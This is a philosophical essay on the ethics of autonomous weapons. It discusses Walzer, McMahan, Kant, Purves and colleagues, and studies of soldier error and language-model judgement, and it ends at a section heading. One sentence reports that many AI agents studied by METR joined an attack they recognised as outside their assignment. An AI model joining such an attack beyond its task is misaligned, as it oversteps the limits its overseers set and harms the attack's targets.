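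The doctrine of double effect would have allowed Richards to throw his bombs without shouting. He was attacking a legitimate target and had no wish to kill civilians, and the deaths might well have been proportionate to the gain. By shouting, he gave any Germans in the cellar a chance to come out firing. Walzer thinks people expect this of a soldier, and does not regard it as heroism beyond the call of duty. He rewrites the doctrine's third condition to require it. A soldier must have a double intention: to hit only the military target, and to reduce the civilian harm he foresees, "accepting costs to himself".

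Walzer says civilians have a right to "due care". He compares them to residents of a street where the gas company is working, who can insist on strict safety standards, though an emergency nearby may justify relaxing them. He gives no formula for how much risk soldiers must accept, but he places the limit roughly where more risk would almost certainly make the operation fail or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated.

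His example of a very high risk is the Allied effort to delay a German atomic bomb by destroying the heavy water plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. The Allies sent commandos instead of bombers because a ground attack was less likely to hurt civilians. Thirty-four men died in the first attempt, and a second succeeded without losses. After the Germans resumed production and tightened security, American aircraft bombed the plant and killed twenty-two civilians. Walzer thinks double effect justified the bombing only at that point.

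### An air strike or a raid

Suppose an army wants to destroy a rocket workshop in a town, and the workshop is important enough to justify up to eight civilian deaths. An air strike would kill six civilians on average and put no soldiers at risk. A ground raid by ten soldiers would kill one civilian on average, but each soldier would have a 10 per cent chance of dying, so on average one soldier would die as well.

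Both plans are proportionate, and the original principle of double effect allows the commander to choose the strike. Walzer's version requires him to send the soldiers, unless the risk is too high for the operation to succeed or be repeated. A 10 per cent risk may be acceptable once, as at Vemork, but a soldier who went on seven such raids would have less than an even chance of surviving them all.

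The raid would also cause fewer deaths on average here, two rather than six, but counting deaths would not always give the same answer as Walzer's rule. If each soldier's risk were 50 per cent, both plans would cause six deaths on average. Someone who only counted deaths would be indifferent, but Walzer would ask whether a raid that loses half its men could still succeed. If it could, and nobody needed to repeat it, his rule would still favour the raid.

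Now suppose that machines can carry out the raid and would also kill one civilian on average. The machines keep soldiers as safe as the air strike does, so double intention requires the commander to choose them over the strike. He also has no good reason to send the ten soldiers. The machines could take more care than Richards did. They could call into a cellar, wait, and call again, because an enemy hiding there could destroy only equipment. Walzer limits the duty of care largely because taking care endangers soldiers, so an army with no soldiers at risk should accept more delay and more lost equipment before it endangers civilians.

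Machines are not always preferable, however. If they would kill three civilians on average and the soldiers only one, sending the soldiers would save two civilians but lose one soldier. Walzer says that armies must risk soldiers before they kill civilians, so he would probably favour sending the soldiers. A commander cannot choose the machines just because they keep his own men safe.

A critic might object that no machine can accept costs "to himself", and that a soldier's willingness to risk his life is itself a form of respect for civilians. Walzer gives this some support when he says he looks for a sign of positive commitment to saving civilians. But his comparison with the gas company suggests that the risk matters mainly because taking care is often dangerous. Residents have a right to careful work, and would have no complaint if the company could work just as carefully without endangering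 its workmen.

Walzer described a more recent case in an interview with the West Point Center for Oral History (2015). An American colonel had told him about soldiers in Afghanistan who come under fire from the roof of a small apartment building and do not know whether a family is inside. They can send someone in to look, try to reach a neighbouring roof to shoot from, or withdraw. Calling in artillery would be safer for them but might kill a family. A machine could enter the building at no risk to a soldier.

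That machine would not have to be autonomous, however. A soldier could steer it by remote control, look through its camera and decide whether to fire. Double intention gives armies a reason to keep soldiers out of danger, but not, in itself, a reason to take the decision away from them. It favours an autonomous weapon only where remote control would work less well, for instance because the enemy is jamming the signal.

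Danger also affects how well soldiers judge. Walzer told Haaretz (2026) that massacres in Vietnam generally happened because young officers panicked. An Israeli officer had told him that a commander who stays calm in an ambush at a tunnel entrance can usually get his men out without artillery or aircraft, which kill many civilians. If only machines were ambushed, the commander could abandon them and would not need artillery to save anyone.

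### When one side risks only machines

If one army sends machines and the other sends men, the two sides no longer share the danger. The moral equality of soldiers is about rights, so this does not in itself refute it. The men facing the machines may still attack the other side's soldiers, including commanders and technicians far from the fighting. On Walzer's account of munitions workers, they could probably also attack engineers who write targeting software, but only while those engineers are at work. High-altitude bombing had already made it hard for some soldiers to hit back, and Walzer did not conclude that bomber crews had lost their right to kill.

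Walzer's reason for letting soldiers kill one another becomes weaker when the other side sends only machines. A rifleman loses his immunity because he is dangerous, but if nobody is within his range, he endangers only equipment. Walzer could answer that the man belongs to an army that is dangerous to others. That would keep him a lawful target, but killing him would be harder to justify if the machines could wait and capture him at no risk to anyone.

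Skerker and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons violate moral equality, which they understand as a kind of contract between soldiers. They hold that everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones that protect their own people. A soldier does so partly by giving up his right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who serve a basically just state and obey the rules of war. They give up the same right in return, so each side may attack the other without wronging it. The contract is a model of what a soldier accepts by taking on the role, and no one actually signs it.

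On this view a person can give up such a right only to someone who can bear duties. A duty-bearer must understand moral rules as moral, not just follow them, and must appreciate what a human life is worth. Skerker and colleagues argue that a machine cannot do this, so no soldier has given it permission to kill him. Nor can an officer pass his own permission on to the machine. A client who lets her tax accountant read her financial papers has not agreed to let him send them to another firm. The officer who launches an autonomous weapon therefore wrongs the enemy soldiers it kills, even if all of them were lawful targets, just as he would if he sent an army of trained dogs.

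An obvious reply is that the weapon is either a tool or an agent. If it is a tool, the officer does the killing, and he has permission. If it can follow the rules of war, it may be enough of an agent to receive permission itself. Skerker and colleagues accept this reply for simple weapons and apply their argument only to sophisticated ones that would obey the rules at least as well as soldiers do. They deny that such a weapon must be a moral agent. Soldiers break the rules through bad moral judgement, but also because they mistake a camera for a gun or react too slowly. A machine with no moral judgement could still have a better record if it made fewer of these other mistakes.

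This defence shows that good behaviour does not prove moral agency, but it strangely implies that an officer may use a crude weapon that fires at anything shaped like a man with a rifle, yet wrongs the enemy by using a sophisticated one that recognises surrender. Skerker and colleagues say that the sophisticated weapon targets people on its own, but so does the crude one. They need to explain what makes a weapon more than a tool, so that it can take over the officer's task, without making it a moral agent.

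The terms of the contract are also open to dispute. Soldiers accept the rules of war partly because both sides benefit from them. A soldier deciding in advance might agree to face machines if they were less likely than frightened men to shoot him after he surrendered. Skerker and colleagues reply that better treatment does not supply the missing permission. But moral equality alone does not settle whether soldiers would withhold permission, which is the point in dispute.

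Walzer's own theory does not depend on such a contract, because his soldiers lose their immunity by becoming dangerous, not by permitting only some attackers to target them. Conscripts are also central to his account, whereas Skerker and colleagues build their model around volunteers and do not argue here for extending it to conscripts.

### McMahan's objection

The philosopher Jeff McMahan rejects moral equality. Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, explains that McMahan applies the ethics of ordinary self-defence to war. On McMahan's view, people become liable to be killed by being responsible for an unjustified threat, not merely by being dangerous. If a man who has lost his job attacks his former boss with a gun, the boss may shoot back, but the attacker does not then gain a right to kill the boss in self-defence. Similarly, soldiers who resist an unjust invasion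 pose a justified threat, so an invader who kills them wrongs them even if he obeys every rule of *jus in bello*.

Walzer points out that states coerce and deceive their soldiers, but this doesn't fully explain why soldiers fighting an unjust war may kill. *Hands Up Who Wants to Die?* (Sparrow 2005) reports Igor Primoratz's objection that coercion and deception can at most excuse a soldier for fighting in such a war, and an excuse is not a right to kill. Primoratz adds that if pressure and ignorance excuse the soldier for taking part, they should also excuse him when he follows orders to commit a war crime. Walzer can fairly reply that a soldier knows much more about a prisoner in front of him than about the justice of the war. This explains why people blame him for shooting the prisoner and not for the invasion, but it doesn't show that he may kill the defenders.

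Reichberg (2013), in *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, denies that the traditional just war theorists expressly developed the principle of moral equality.

McMahan's theory has trouble setting how much responsibility for an unjust war makes a person liable to be killed. If a small share is enough, many civilians who supported the war are liable too. If it takes a large share, many invading soldiers are not liable, and the defenders cannot tell which ones are. Lazar concludes that McMahan must either allow far more killing of civilians than most people would accept or become a pacifist in practice. Lazar still finds McMahan's criticism of moral equality persuasive. McMahan thinks the law can go on treating soldiers on both sides equally.

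If McMahan is right, the argument of Skerker and colleagues rests on a false premise. They suggest it would still explain why people who believe in moral equality find killing by machines repugnant, but a feeling based on a false belief is a poor reason for a ban. An aggressor wrongs the defenders he kills whether he uses soldiers or machines. A defender may kill an invader because of what the invader has done, and it is hard to see why the invader should regain his immunity when the defender uses a machine. Objections about respect or responsibility could still hold, because they do not depend on moral equality.

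McMahan's view also suggests an objection to machine armies that Walzer's does not. McMahan hopes that soldiers who believed they could fight justly only for a just cause would be more careful about which wars they joined, and that fewer wars would result. A government with enough autonomous weapons would need fewer willing soldiers. This is a serious political worry, but it concerns how easily governments can start wars, and it applies to any weapon that lets a few people do the work of an army.

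### Rights and supreme emergencies

Walzer and Kant both hold that persons have rights that an army may not trade for military advantage. In 1943 Moroccan mercenaries fought with Free French forces in Italy on terms that allowed them to rape and plunder. Walzer objects mainly that these terms treated women as prizes and not as persons. Kant would have said that they used women merely as a means. Walzer thinks that an objection based only on results, such as that rape does little to win battles, misses this point.

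Kant reaches such judgements from a law of reason, and Walzer from historical cases. Walzer told the West Point Center for Oral History that he wrote his book partly in reaction to philosophers he knew who relied on "weird hypothetical cases". He also described just war theory as morality adapted to the circumstances of war. A police officer chasing a criminal into a crowd may not decide that five bystander deaths would be proportionate, but soldiers have to make calculations of that kind.

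The biggest practical difference is Walzer's exception for supreme emergencies, in which leaders may attack even civilians. The danger must be imminent and extraordinary, such as the enslavement or massacre of a whole people, and leaders must have no other way to prevent it. Walzer thinks Britain met these conditions for two years after the fall of France in 1940, when its bombers were its only offensive weapon against Germany and could hit no target smaller than a fairly large city. By July 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, and Britain had other ways to win. Most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after the emergency had passed, and Walzer condemns those later attacks.

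Walzer thinks victims keep their full rights even in an emergency. Leaders who override those rights must bear the guilt, a problem he elsewhere calls dirty hands. He also rejects the idea that soldiers may break more rules the more just their cause is, because most soldiers believe their cause is just.

Kant allowed no such exception. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he discusses a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank to save himself. Kant thought no penal law could deter the man, but denied that necessity made his act right. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he defended a version of the saying that justice must be done even if the world perishes. Walzer thinks few people could accept this, and his own rule is to do justice unless the heavens really are about to fall.

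Walzer's theory is therefore a poor basis for an absolute ban on autonomous weapons. If a state may bomb civilians to prevent a Nazi conquest, it could surely use autonomous weapons against enemy soldiers for the same purpose. A Kantian who believed that such weapons violate the dignity of their targets would have to refuse them even then. Walzer's exception is narrow, though, and would not cover a state that only wanted to win sooner or lose fewer of its own soldiers.

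### Walzer on drones

Walzer does not appear to have published a developed argument about autonomous weapons. He has written about remotely piloted drones, where a human still chooses the target. Walzer (2016), in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, holds that the moral limits on targeted killing are the same whether or not the killer uses a drone. He worries that drones are so easy to use, and carry so little military or political risk, that governments will use them more often and relax the rules. He believes that American presidents had already relaxed them without public debate.

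He made a similar point in *Targeted Killing and Drone Warfare*, an earlier essay for Dissent, a magazine he long co-edited. He admitted there that the old arguments still made sense to him but left him uneasy. Dissent also quotes him as saying that citizens should know the criteria for drone strikes, and that a president should not order one without the consent of people independent of his office and the CIA.

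This worry counts against the advantage that double intention gives to machines. In the rocket workshop example, a machine raid kills one civilian on average and an air strike kills six. If commanders ordered seven such raids where they would once have ordered one air strike, more civilians would die. The benefit of the safer method depends on commanders continuing to demand an equally good reason for each attack.

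Standards can slip with any weapon. Walzer told Haaretz that American television viewers saw bombed six- or seven-storey buildings in Gaza collapse, then heard an Israeli spokesman say that a Hamas observation unit had been on the roof. He thought the unit's presence did not justify destroying forty apartments. For drones, his remedy is public criteria and independent review, which governments could also apply to autonomous weapons.

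Walzer's account of these duties does not imply that only a moral agent may decide to kill. His concern about drones is with the people who order the attacks, and it would remain if a human pilot fired every missile. Later writers have added the requirement of human agency to his theory. Skerker and colleagues do so by treating moral equality as a contract, and Filler does so by arguing that commanders must themselves carry the moral burden of killing.

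## Moral judgement and acting for moral reasons

A soldier who knows he may not shoot people who surrender still has to recognise that the man in front of him is surrendering. Kant called this ability the power of judgement, and his universal-law test also relies on it. Many critics of autonomous weapons say judgement is the capacity that premise 2 of the four-premise argument requires. Others say it is the ability to act for moral reasons, which a weapon might lack even if it got every case right.

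### Kant's regress

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant distinguished having a rule from knowing when it applies. He argued that logic could not provide instructions for applying rules, because those instructions would themselves be rules that someone had to apply.

A soldier must at some point apply a rule without a further rule to guide him. For example, an army may forbid attacking anyone who is surrendering. An officer tells a recruit that a man surrenders when he puts down his weapon and raises his hands, but the recruit then meets a man who has dropped his rifle and still has a knife on his belt. The officer could add that a sheathed knife does not count, but the recruit might next meet a man whose knife is half drawn. Each of the officer's answers is general, and the recruit has to match it to a particular man. If he needed another rule for each match, he would never finish.

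Kant concluded that judgement, which he called "mother wit", is a talent that people can practise but cannot be taught. A doctor or a judge may know the rules of his profession well enough to teach them and still misapply them, either because he lacks the talent or because he has had too little practice with examples and real cases. Kant made a similar point in the *Groundwork*, writing that moral laws require judgement sharpened by experience, partly to tell which cases they apply to.

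The regress of rules for applying rules is a serious problem for an engineer who hopes to write down a rule for every situation, but it does not show that a machine cannot apply rules at all. A computer's circuits carry out its instructions without looking up a further rule, and a trained soldier doesn't look one up either. The important question is whether the machine applies its rules to the right cases, as a good soldier does.

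### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two arguments against autonomous weapons. The first concerns judgement:

1. A computer program can exercise moral judgement only if someone can codify moral judgement.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. Therefore no computer program, including one in a weapon, can exercise moral judgement.

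To codify moral judgement, as they define it, is to capture the true moral theory in universal rules that a morally uneducated person could apply competently in any situation. This standard is demanding because the rules would have to work even for someone with no moral sense.

The second premise draws on several moral philosophers. John McDowell argued that however carefully someone draws up a moral code, there will be cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgement depends on general principles. He held that the same fact can count for an act in one case and against it in another. A woman's running towards a checkpoint may be a reason to fire if she is wearing a bomb, but a reason to hold fire if she is chasing her child. The premise does not depend on Dancy's view. Purves and his co-authors point out that philosophers who believe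 in moral rules, such as John Stuart Mill, also admit that the rules have exceptions or take judgement to apply.

Steele and Heinze, in *From Smart to Autonomous Weapons*, give a just war version of the argument. They repeat John Kaag and Whitley Kaufman's suggestion that if morality did reduce to a set of rules, people would probably have discovered many of them long ago. In a case they describe from the Iraq War, the Mahdi Militia used a child as a forward observer, someone who watches the enemy and passes on targeting information. The laws of war allow soldiers to attack forward observers, but American soldiers declined on moral grounds to shoot the child. Steele and Heinze expect that a robot instructed to attack forward observers would have fired.

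A programmer could fix this by adding a rule that the weapon must never fire at anyone who looks like a child. The weapon would then get the Iraqi case right, with little downside, without understanding why. But an army might want an exception if the child was directing mortar fire onto a crowded hospital, and then an exception to that exception if soldiers could silence the mortar instead. One hard case cannot show that codification is impossible, because someone can always add a rule for it. The second premise is true only if the additions never end, which is harder to prove.

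Proportionality seems less suited to rules than discrimination does. Steele and Heinze ask how many civilians a weapon may kill to destroy a single enemy radar, and they think that some civilians, such as children, count for more than others, such as munitions workers. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, agrees that machines will struggle here, because there is often no common scale for comparing civilian harm with military advantage. For example, an attack might ruin a town's water supply to destroy one tank with four soldiers inside. But Heller sees no reason to believe that soldiers make these comparisons any better, and reports that many military lawyers doubt whether they can apply the test at all. If nobody can say what the right answer is, critics cannot easily show that machines get it wrong more often than soldiers do.

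### Systems that learn from examples

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagined fairly limited weapons that could choose targets well but could not play a quiz game, diagnose an illness from its symptoms or pass for human in conversation. Their first premise is plausible for software in which programmers write out each step of the decision, but engineers now build many systems differently.

MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, proposed that robots could learn morality the way neural networks are trained, by copying people's unsystematic moral reactions. A neural network is a program that contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are initially close to random. Engineers give it an example, such as a photograph with the label "surrendering", compare its output with the label, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction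 that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions on many examples, the network may correctly classify new photographs, although nobody has written a rule for recognising surrender.

Purves and his co-authors could answer that a trained network is still a program, since a clerk with no moral education could in principle calculate its output by multiplying and adding with pencil and paper. But if the clerk's calculation counts as a code, the second premise has to mean that no calculation of any length could match good moral judgement, which McDowell and Dancy did not show. They were discussing principles that a person could state and follow, and a network's billions of weights are not principles of that kind. If the calculation does not count as a code, the first premise is false, because a network might judge well without one.

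Purves and his co-authors say that their claims, if true, hold for every future machine. But once a machine can learn without a moral code, only tests can show how closely its verdicts match those of a good judge. Purves and his co-authors also mention other things that moral judgement might require, including consciousness, practical wisdom and the ability to adjust one's principles and one's reactions to cases until they fit together. Objections based on these requirements would need separate arguments, because they do not follow from the impossibility of a moral code.

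Kant's remarks on examples do not settle the matter either. He thought examples sharpen a talent the learner already has, but an untrained network has no such talent. A Kantian might add that the network only matches patterns, whereas judging means taking a case to fall under a rule and standing behind that verdict. Ramos (2026) draws the same contrast in *We Shot the Wrong People*: "AI computes; it does not judge." This objection concerns what judging is, so it would remain even if the machine never made a mistake.

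Learning from examples creates a practical danger that written rules do not. If every surrendering man in the training photographs is standing in daylight, the network may learn to rely on the daylight. An officer who suspects that a recruit has misunderstood can ask him how he tells who is surrendering, whereas an engineer has to think of testing the network on night-time photographs.

### Tests of current models

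Experiments on language models give some idea of how machines trained on huge quantities of text handle legal and moral questions. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetically they presented the defendant and in whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, whereas the model followed precedent and was largely unaffected by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, as law students had been. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like the judges, but none worked.

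*Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated the exercise with a newer model, GPT-5, and a road accident case that 61 federal judges had decided. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time.

These results suggest that learned systems can apply stated law to new facts, and more consistently than experienced professionals can. That ability would be useful in a weapon that must not attack a hated enemy after he surrenders, but less useful in the case of the child observer, where the soldiers behaved better than the law required.

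Language models show a different weakness in moral dilemmas. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the participants when self-interest conflicted with the common good, and more inclined to do nothing when breaking a moral rule would produce a better outcome. A second study with 474 people found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no". Such a model may advise against an act when asked whether to do it, but against refraining when asked whether to refrain. Somebody whose verdict depends on the wording in this way is not judging the case. The bias probably comes from the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, so developers may be able to remove it.

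All of these experiments used written descriptions, in which somebody had already selected the relevant facts. A model given the sentence "a militia is using a child as an observer" does not have to identify the small figure on the roof as a child, or determine whether the child is there willingly. For Kant, judgement is largely a matter of recognising that a particular case is of a certain kind. High scores on written cases therefore do not show that a weapon would judge as well from camera images.

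A machine that judges a case correctly may still act wrongly. Many of the AI agents that METR studied after the Hugging Face attack recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway. This does not prove that they lacked judgement, since people also do what they know to be wrong, but it means that an army would have to test what a weapon does as well as how it classifies cases.

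### How well soldiers judge

A critic whose argument relies on human judgement has to say how well people exercise it in battle. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. They were twenty hours into a firefight that would last twenty-seven, had already taken casualties and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-powered scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire. It fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

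Purves and his co-authors distinguish three kinds of mistake that a soldier or a weapon can make. An empirical mistake is an error about the facts. A practical mistake is a failure to carry out a sound decision, for instance by firing too late. A moral mistake is a wrong choice made despite knowing the facts and being able to act on them. Ramos made an empirical mistake, because he knew whom he was allowed to shoot and would not have given the order if he had known who was there.

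Ramos still argues that humans should keep the decision to kill in close combat. He would allow autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. He writes that a child crouching by a city street might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and that soldiers use context and social cues to work out which. He also grants that a system that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented his own mistake. A weapon working from the same intercepts and reports would probably have made the same mistake, unless it also tracked the position of every Ranger. His experience is therefore good evidence that soldiers need better information, but weaker evidence that a human must make the final choice.

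Heller, who denies that an autonomous weapon decides anything, thinks critics compare it with an idealised human soldier. In an example from Human Rights Watch, a frightened mother runs after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. Human Rights Watch expects a human soldier to understand her fear and the children's game. Heller accepts that if the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing helpful, a soldier would be better able than a machine to understand the situation. In his more realistic version, the children are fifteen and the soldier is a terrified new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a close friend die. Heller thinks this soldier is very likely to make a serious mistake.

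The psychological research that he collects gives some support to this prediction:

- In a Norwegian study, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived military cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants.
- Police officers in a state of high anxiety made almost twice as many wrong decisions about whether to shoot, with an error rate of nearly 20 per cent.
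- Students holding a gun were more likely to mistake a harmless object in someone else's hand for a gun than students holding a ball.
- Stress and lack of sleep impaired the thinking of experienced Army Rangers and Navy SEALs more than being drunk would have done.

Heller doubts that training can solve the problem. In a realistic simulation of air defence at sea, experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. The order in which they received the evidence strongly affected their decisions, and they remembered more of the evidence that supported their conclusions.

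Most of these errors are mistakes of fact, and better sensors might prevent many of them. The Norwegian result is different, because the cadets were willing to fire without knowing who the people were. But even this shows only that exhausted people fail to use their moral judgement, and Premise 2 is about having the capacity for it, which they still do. Heller's evidence therefore cannot refute the view that only beings with moral judgement may decide to kill. It does make that view harder to accept, because civilians may die if armies insist on human judgement in conditions where people judge badly.

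The evidence also does not establish how machines would perform in the same conditions. In 2021 an American drone strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force general who investigated the strike blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The military expected a suicide attack in that place from a car of a particular make and model, and the operators watching a matching car discounted signs that they had the wrong person. A machine that never tires would still have hit the same family if it had been ordered to destroy such a car.

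Adding a computer to a human crew does not reliably improve its decisions. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Steele and Heinze say the ship's Aegis targeting computer mistook the airliner for a fighter and the crew trusted it over their own judgement. According to Heller, the crew ignored correct information from Aegis that the aircraft was climbing. The US Navy's inquiry supports Heller on this point, since the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending.

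### Automating the rule of law

MacIntosh reaches a conclusion like Heller's from the values behind law. The rule of law means that the same principles apply to everyone, whoever is in charge. Human officials fall short because they are biased, weak-willed and easily tired. MacIntosh argues that a commitment to the rule of law therefore requires people to automate it as far as they can, including in war. People would still design the machines, but they could do so at leisure, with colleagues and interest groups checking their work for bias.

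He gives the example of a country that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears that its allies will use the weapons it supplies for revenge. He suggests that autonomous weapons programmed by the outside country might spare more lives and make a lasting peace more likely. Perhaps they would, if the outsiders were impartial. Automation removes the bias of the soldier in the field but not that of the programmer, and every copy of the weapon will repeat any bias that reviewers miss. An army of ten thousand soldiers has many prejudices, but some soldiers will object to an order that others would carry out.

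MacIntosh also responds to the argument about codes by pointing out that no one in a legal system has to master all of morality. Police officers do not write laws, and an expert in gathering evidence need not know how to select a jury. A robot would likewise need only enough moral competence for its own role. *A case for "killer robots"* describes a related proposal by Burri (2018) that a weapon does not need sophisticated moral reasoning if a conscientious commander uses it only where it can identify conditions that are enough to make an attack permissible. A short code may cover an attack on an enemy submarine in an empty stretch of ocean, even if no code covers every situation in war.

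The example of an empty ocean is a good reason to doubt that all autonomous weapons need moral judgement. It also partly supports the critics, because the commander must first exercise the judgement that the weapon lacks, by recognising that the ocean is empty and likely to stay so. Ramos would also accept such weapons at sea, so the disagreement is mainly about crowded places where a commander cannot foresee what the weapon will meet.

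Such places pose a problem for MacIntosh's own account of law. He contrasts a "rote" conception, in which law consists of unambiguous rules that officials apply literally, with a "deliberation" conception, in which people argue about ambiguous rules and how they apply. Automation suits the rote conception much better. Even on that conception, he says, understanding law includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, so a machine that always obeyed would not fully understand it.

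For the second conception, MacIntosh imagines a machine judge that picks at random among the interpretations offered by the parties, then searches past cases for premises that support the resulting verdict. If it finds none, it tries another interpretation. He thinks its verdicts would be good enough, because hard cases often have several defensible answers. That may be acceptable in a contract dispute, but it would be much more disturbing if a weapon chose at random between two defensible readings of a raised hand and then produced a legal argument for having fired. Even if the argument was sound, it would not be the reason the weapon fired.

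### Acting from duty

Kant thought the reason behind an act determines its moral worth. He gives the example of a shopkeeper whose charging of fair prices has no moral worth, because he acts in conformity with duty but not from duty. Kant also describes a man who enjoys helping others until grief leaves him indifferent to them. If he then helps someone solely because he ought to, Kant says, his action has genuine moral worth for the first time. His earlier help was right and deserved praise, but it depended on a feeling he happened to have.

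An autonomous weapon that holds its fire when an enemy surrenders conforms with duty. But unless it has a will of its own, it does not act from duty, so its restraint has no moral worth.

It does not follow that using the weapon is wrong. The shopkeeper's customers pay a fair price and have no complaint against him. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant calls an act's agreement with the law its legality, whatever the motive, and reserves the word morality for acts done because the law requires them. Other people can force someone to behave lawfully, but not to do so for the right reason. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant claims that even a nation of intelligent devils could set up a good state, because the laws would restrain their selfish aims. If the rules of war are like the laws of such a state, a machine could satisfy them without acting from duty.

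Purves, Jenkins and Strawser therefore need a stronger principle than Kant's claim about moral worth. Their second argument supposes that engineers have solved every problem of judgement, so that a weapon always attacks the targets that a wise soldier would attack. It then runs as follows:

1. Someone who kills in war must do so for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon cannot act for the right reasons, because it does not act for reasons at all.
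3. Therefore there is a moral objection to letting it kill, even if it always picks the right target.

To support the first premise, the three philosophers describe a racist who hates an ethnic group and longs to kill its members. When his country goes to war with them for a just cause, he enlists. He obeys the rules of war and kills only lawful targets, but he does it out of hatred. Most people find something wrong with sending him to fight. The philosophers also describe a sociopathic soldier, who kills the right people but is unmoved by the harm he does. An autonomous weapon is more like the sociopath, since it does not hate anyone.

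Purves and his co-authors support the second premise with theories of acting for a reason. T. M. Scanlon thinks it involves something like a belief that a fact counts in favour of an act. Mark Schroeder thinks the fact must strike the agent as important when he thinks about what to do. Purves and his co-authors deny that a machine can have either attitude. Their denial is more convincing for a missile than for an AI agent that writes out considerations for and against an attack before joining it, although the written reasons might not be what moved it. MacIntosh, who is enthusiastic about automation, partly shares their standard. He would let a device choose its own behaviour only if it could do the right things for the right reasons, at least in the settings where people use it, but unlike them he believes engineers might build such a device.

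### Motives and the rules of war

The first premise has some support in the just war tradition, which has long held that a state needs a right intention to go to war. Augustine told the Roman general Boniface to want peace and wage war only out of necessity. But the tradition applied this requirement mainly to the decision to fight. The rules of *jus in bello* are largely about conduct, and a court would not acquit a soldier of killing a prisoner because he acted out of love for his country.

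Walzer's double intention requires a soldier to aim only at the military target and try to reduce the harm to civilians. This is a requirement about his intention, meaning what he is trying to do, rather than his motive, meaning why he wants to do it. The racist soldier could meet it even with a hateful motive, if he intended to hit only enemy combatants and accepted risks to protect civilians, perhaps because he feared prison. Steele and Heinze are right that intentions separate war crimes from accidents, but it does not follow that lawful killing requires a good motive.

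Purves and his co-authors consider the objection that soldiers' private motives are irrelevant because soldiers act for the state. They answer that people do care about a police officer's intentions when he carries out his official duties. That is true, but an officer who arrests a guilty man out of racial hatred has still made a lawful arrest. His motive is a reason to condemn the officer, and perhaps to dismiss him, but it is not a reason to release the prisoner.

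Armies also accept soldiers who fight for pay, for their friends or because the state conscripted them. Some soldiers are sociopaths whom recruiters failed to notice. The three philosophers regard this as regrettable but unavoidable, and say that a policy of sending large numbers of sociopaths to war would be much worse. Many people would agree, but partly because they would expect them to mistreat prisoners and civilians. The example stipulates that these soldiers behave perfectly, but it is hard to be sure that one's reaction takes this into account.

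*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill? (2022)* argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Only an ideal army would be preferable to such weapons on these grounds.

Whether this is correct depends on how much worse it is to kill for a bad reason than for no reason. Suppose 80 soldiers in every 100 kill for the right reasons and 20 kill from hatred. Replacing them with 100 machines removes the 20 bad motives and the 80 good ones. If killing for no reason is wrong to some degree, as Purves and his co-authors believe, the change replaces 20 serious wrongs with 100 lesser ones. The machines are then better only if killing from hatred is more than five times as bad as killing for no reason. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a machine's lack of motive will prefer the machines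 however few of the soldiers are hateful.

The argument also has an awkward consequence for landmines, which Purves and his co-authors accept. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, while a more advanced one might recognise civilians and let them pass. They accept that only the advanced mine is open to their moral objection, because only it chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons, but they add that its ability to spare civilians could outweigh the objection. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the 2015 paper, face a similar difficulty because their argument condemns sophisticated weapons but not crude ones.

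Purves and his co-authors do not call for an absolute ban on autonomous weapons, and for all such weapons they are willing to weigh their objection against lives saved. They could accept that machines were the better choice if soldiers wrongly killed eight civilians in every hundred attacks and machines killed two, but they would still insist that something was wrong with using the machines. Simpson (2024) argues in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* that there is very good reason to think their right-reasons argument unsound.

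The weapon's lack of reasons may also matter less if its behaviour directly expresses the reasons of its human commanders, a possibility that *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* raises. A commander who sends the weapon against an invading unit has a reason to attack that unit, even though he has never thought about the particular man it will kill. The same is true of an artillery officer who shells the unit from ten miles away, and few people would say he kills for no reason.

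## Consciousness

A creature has phenomenal consciousness if there is something it is like to be that creature. A weapon without it could still hold its fire every time an enemy surrendered. Many people suspect that phenomenal consciousness is the real difference between a soldier and a machine, and some philosophers think premise 2 of the four-premise argument requires it. It is less clear that Kant would agree, because much of what he wrote about consciousness concerns something else.

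### Experience, self-awareness and the "I think"

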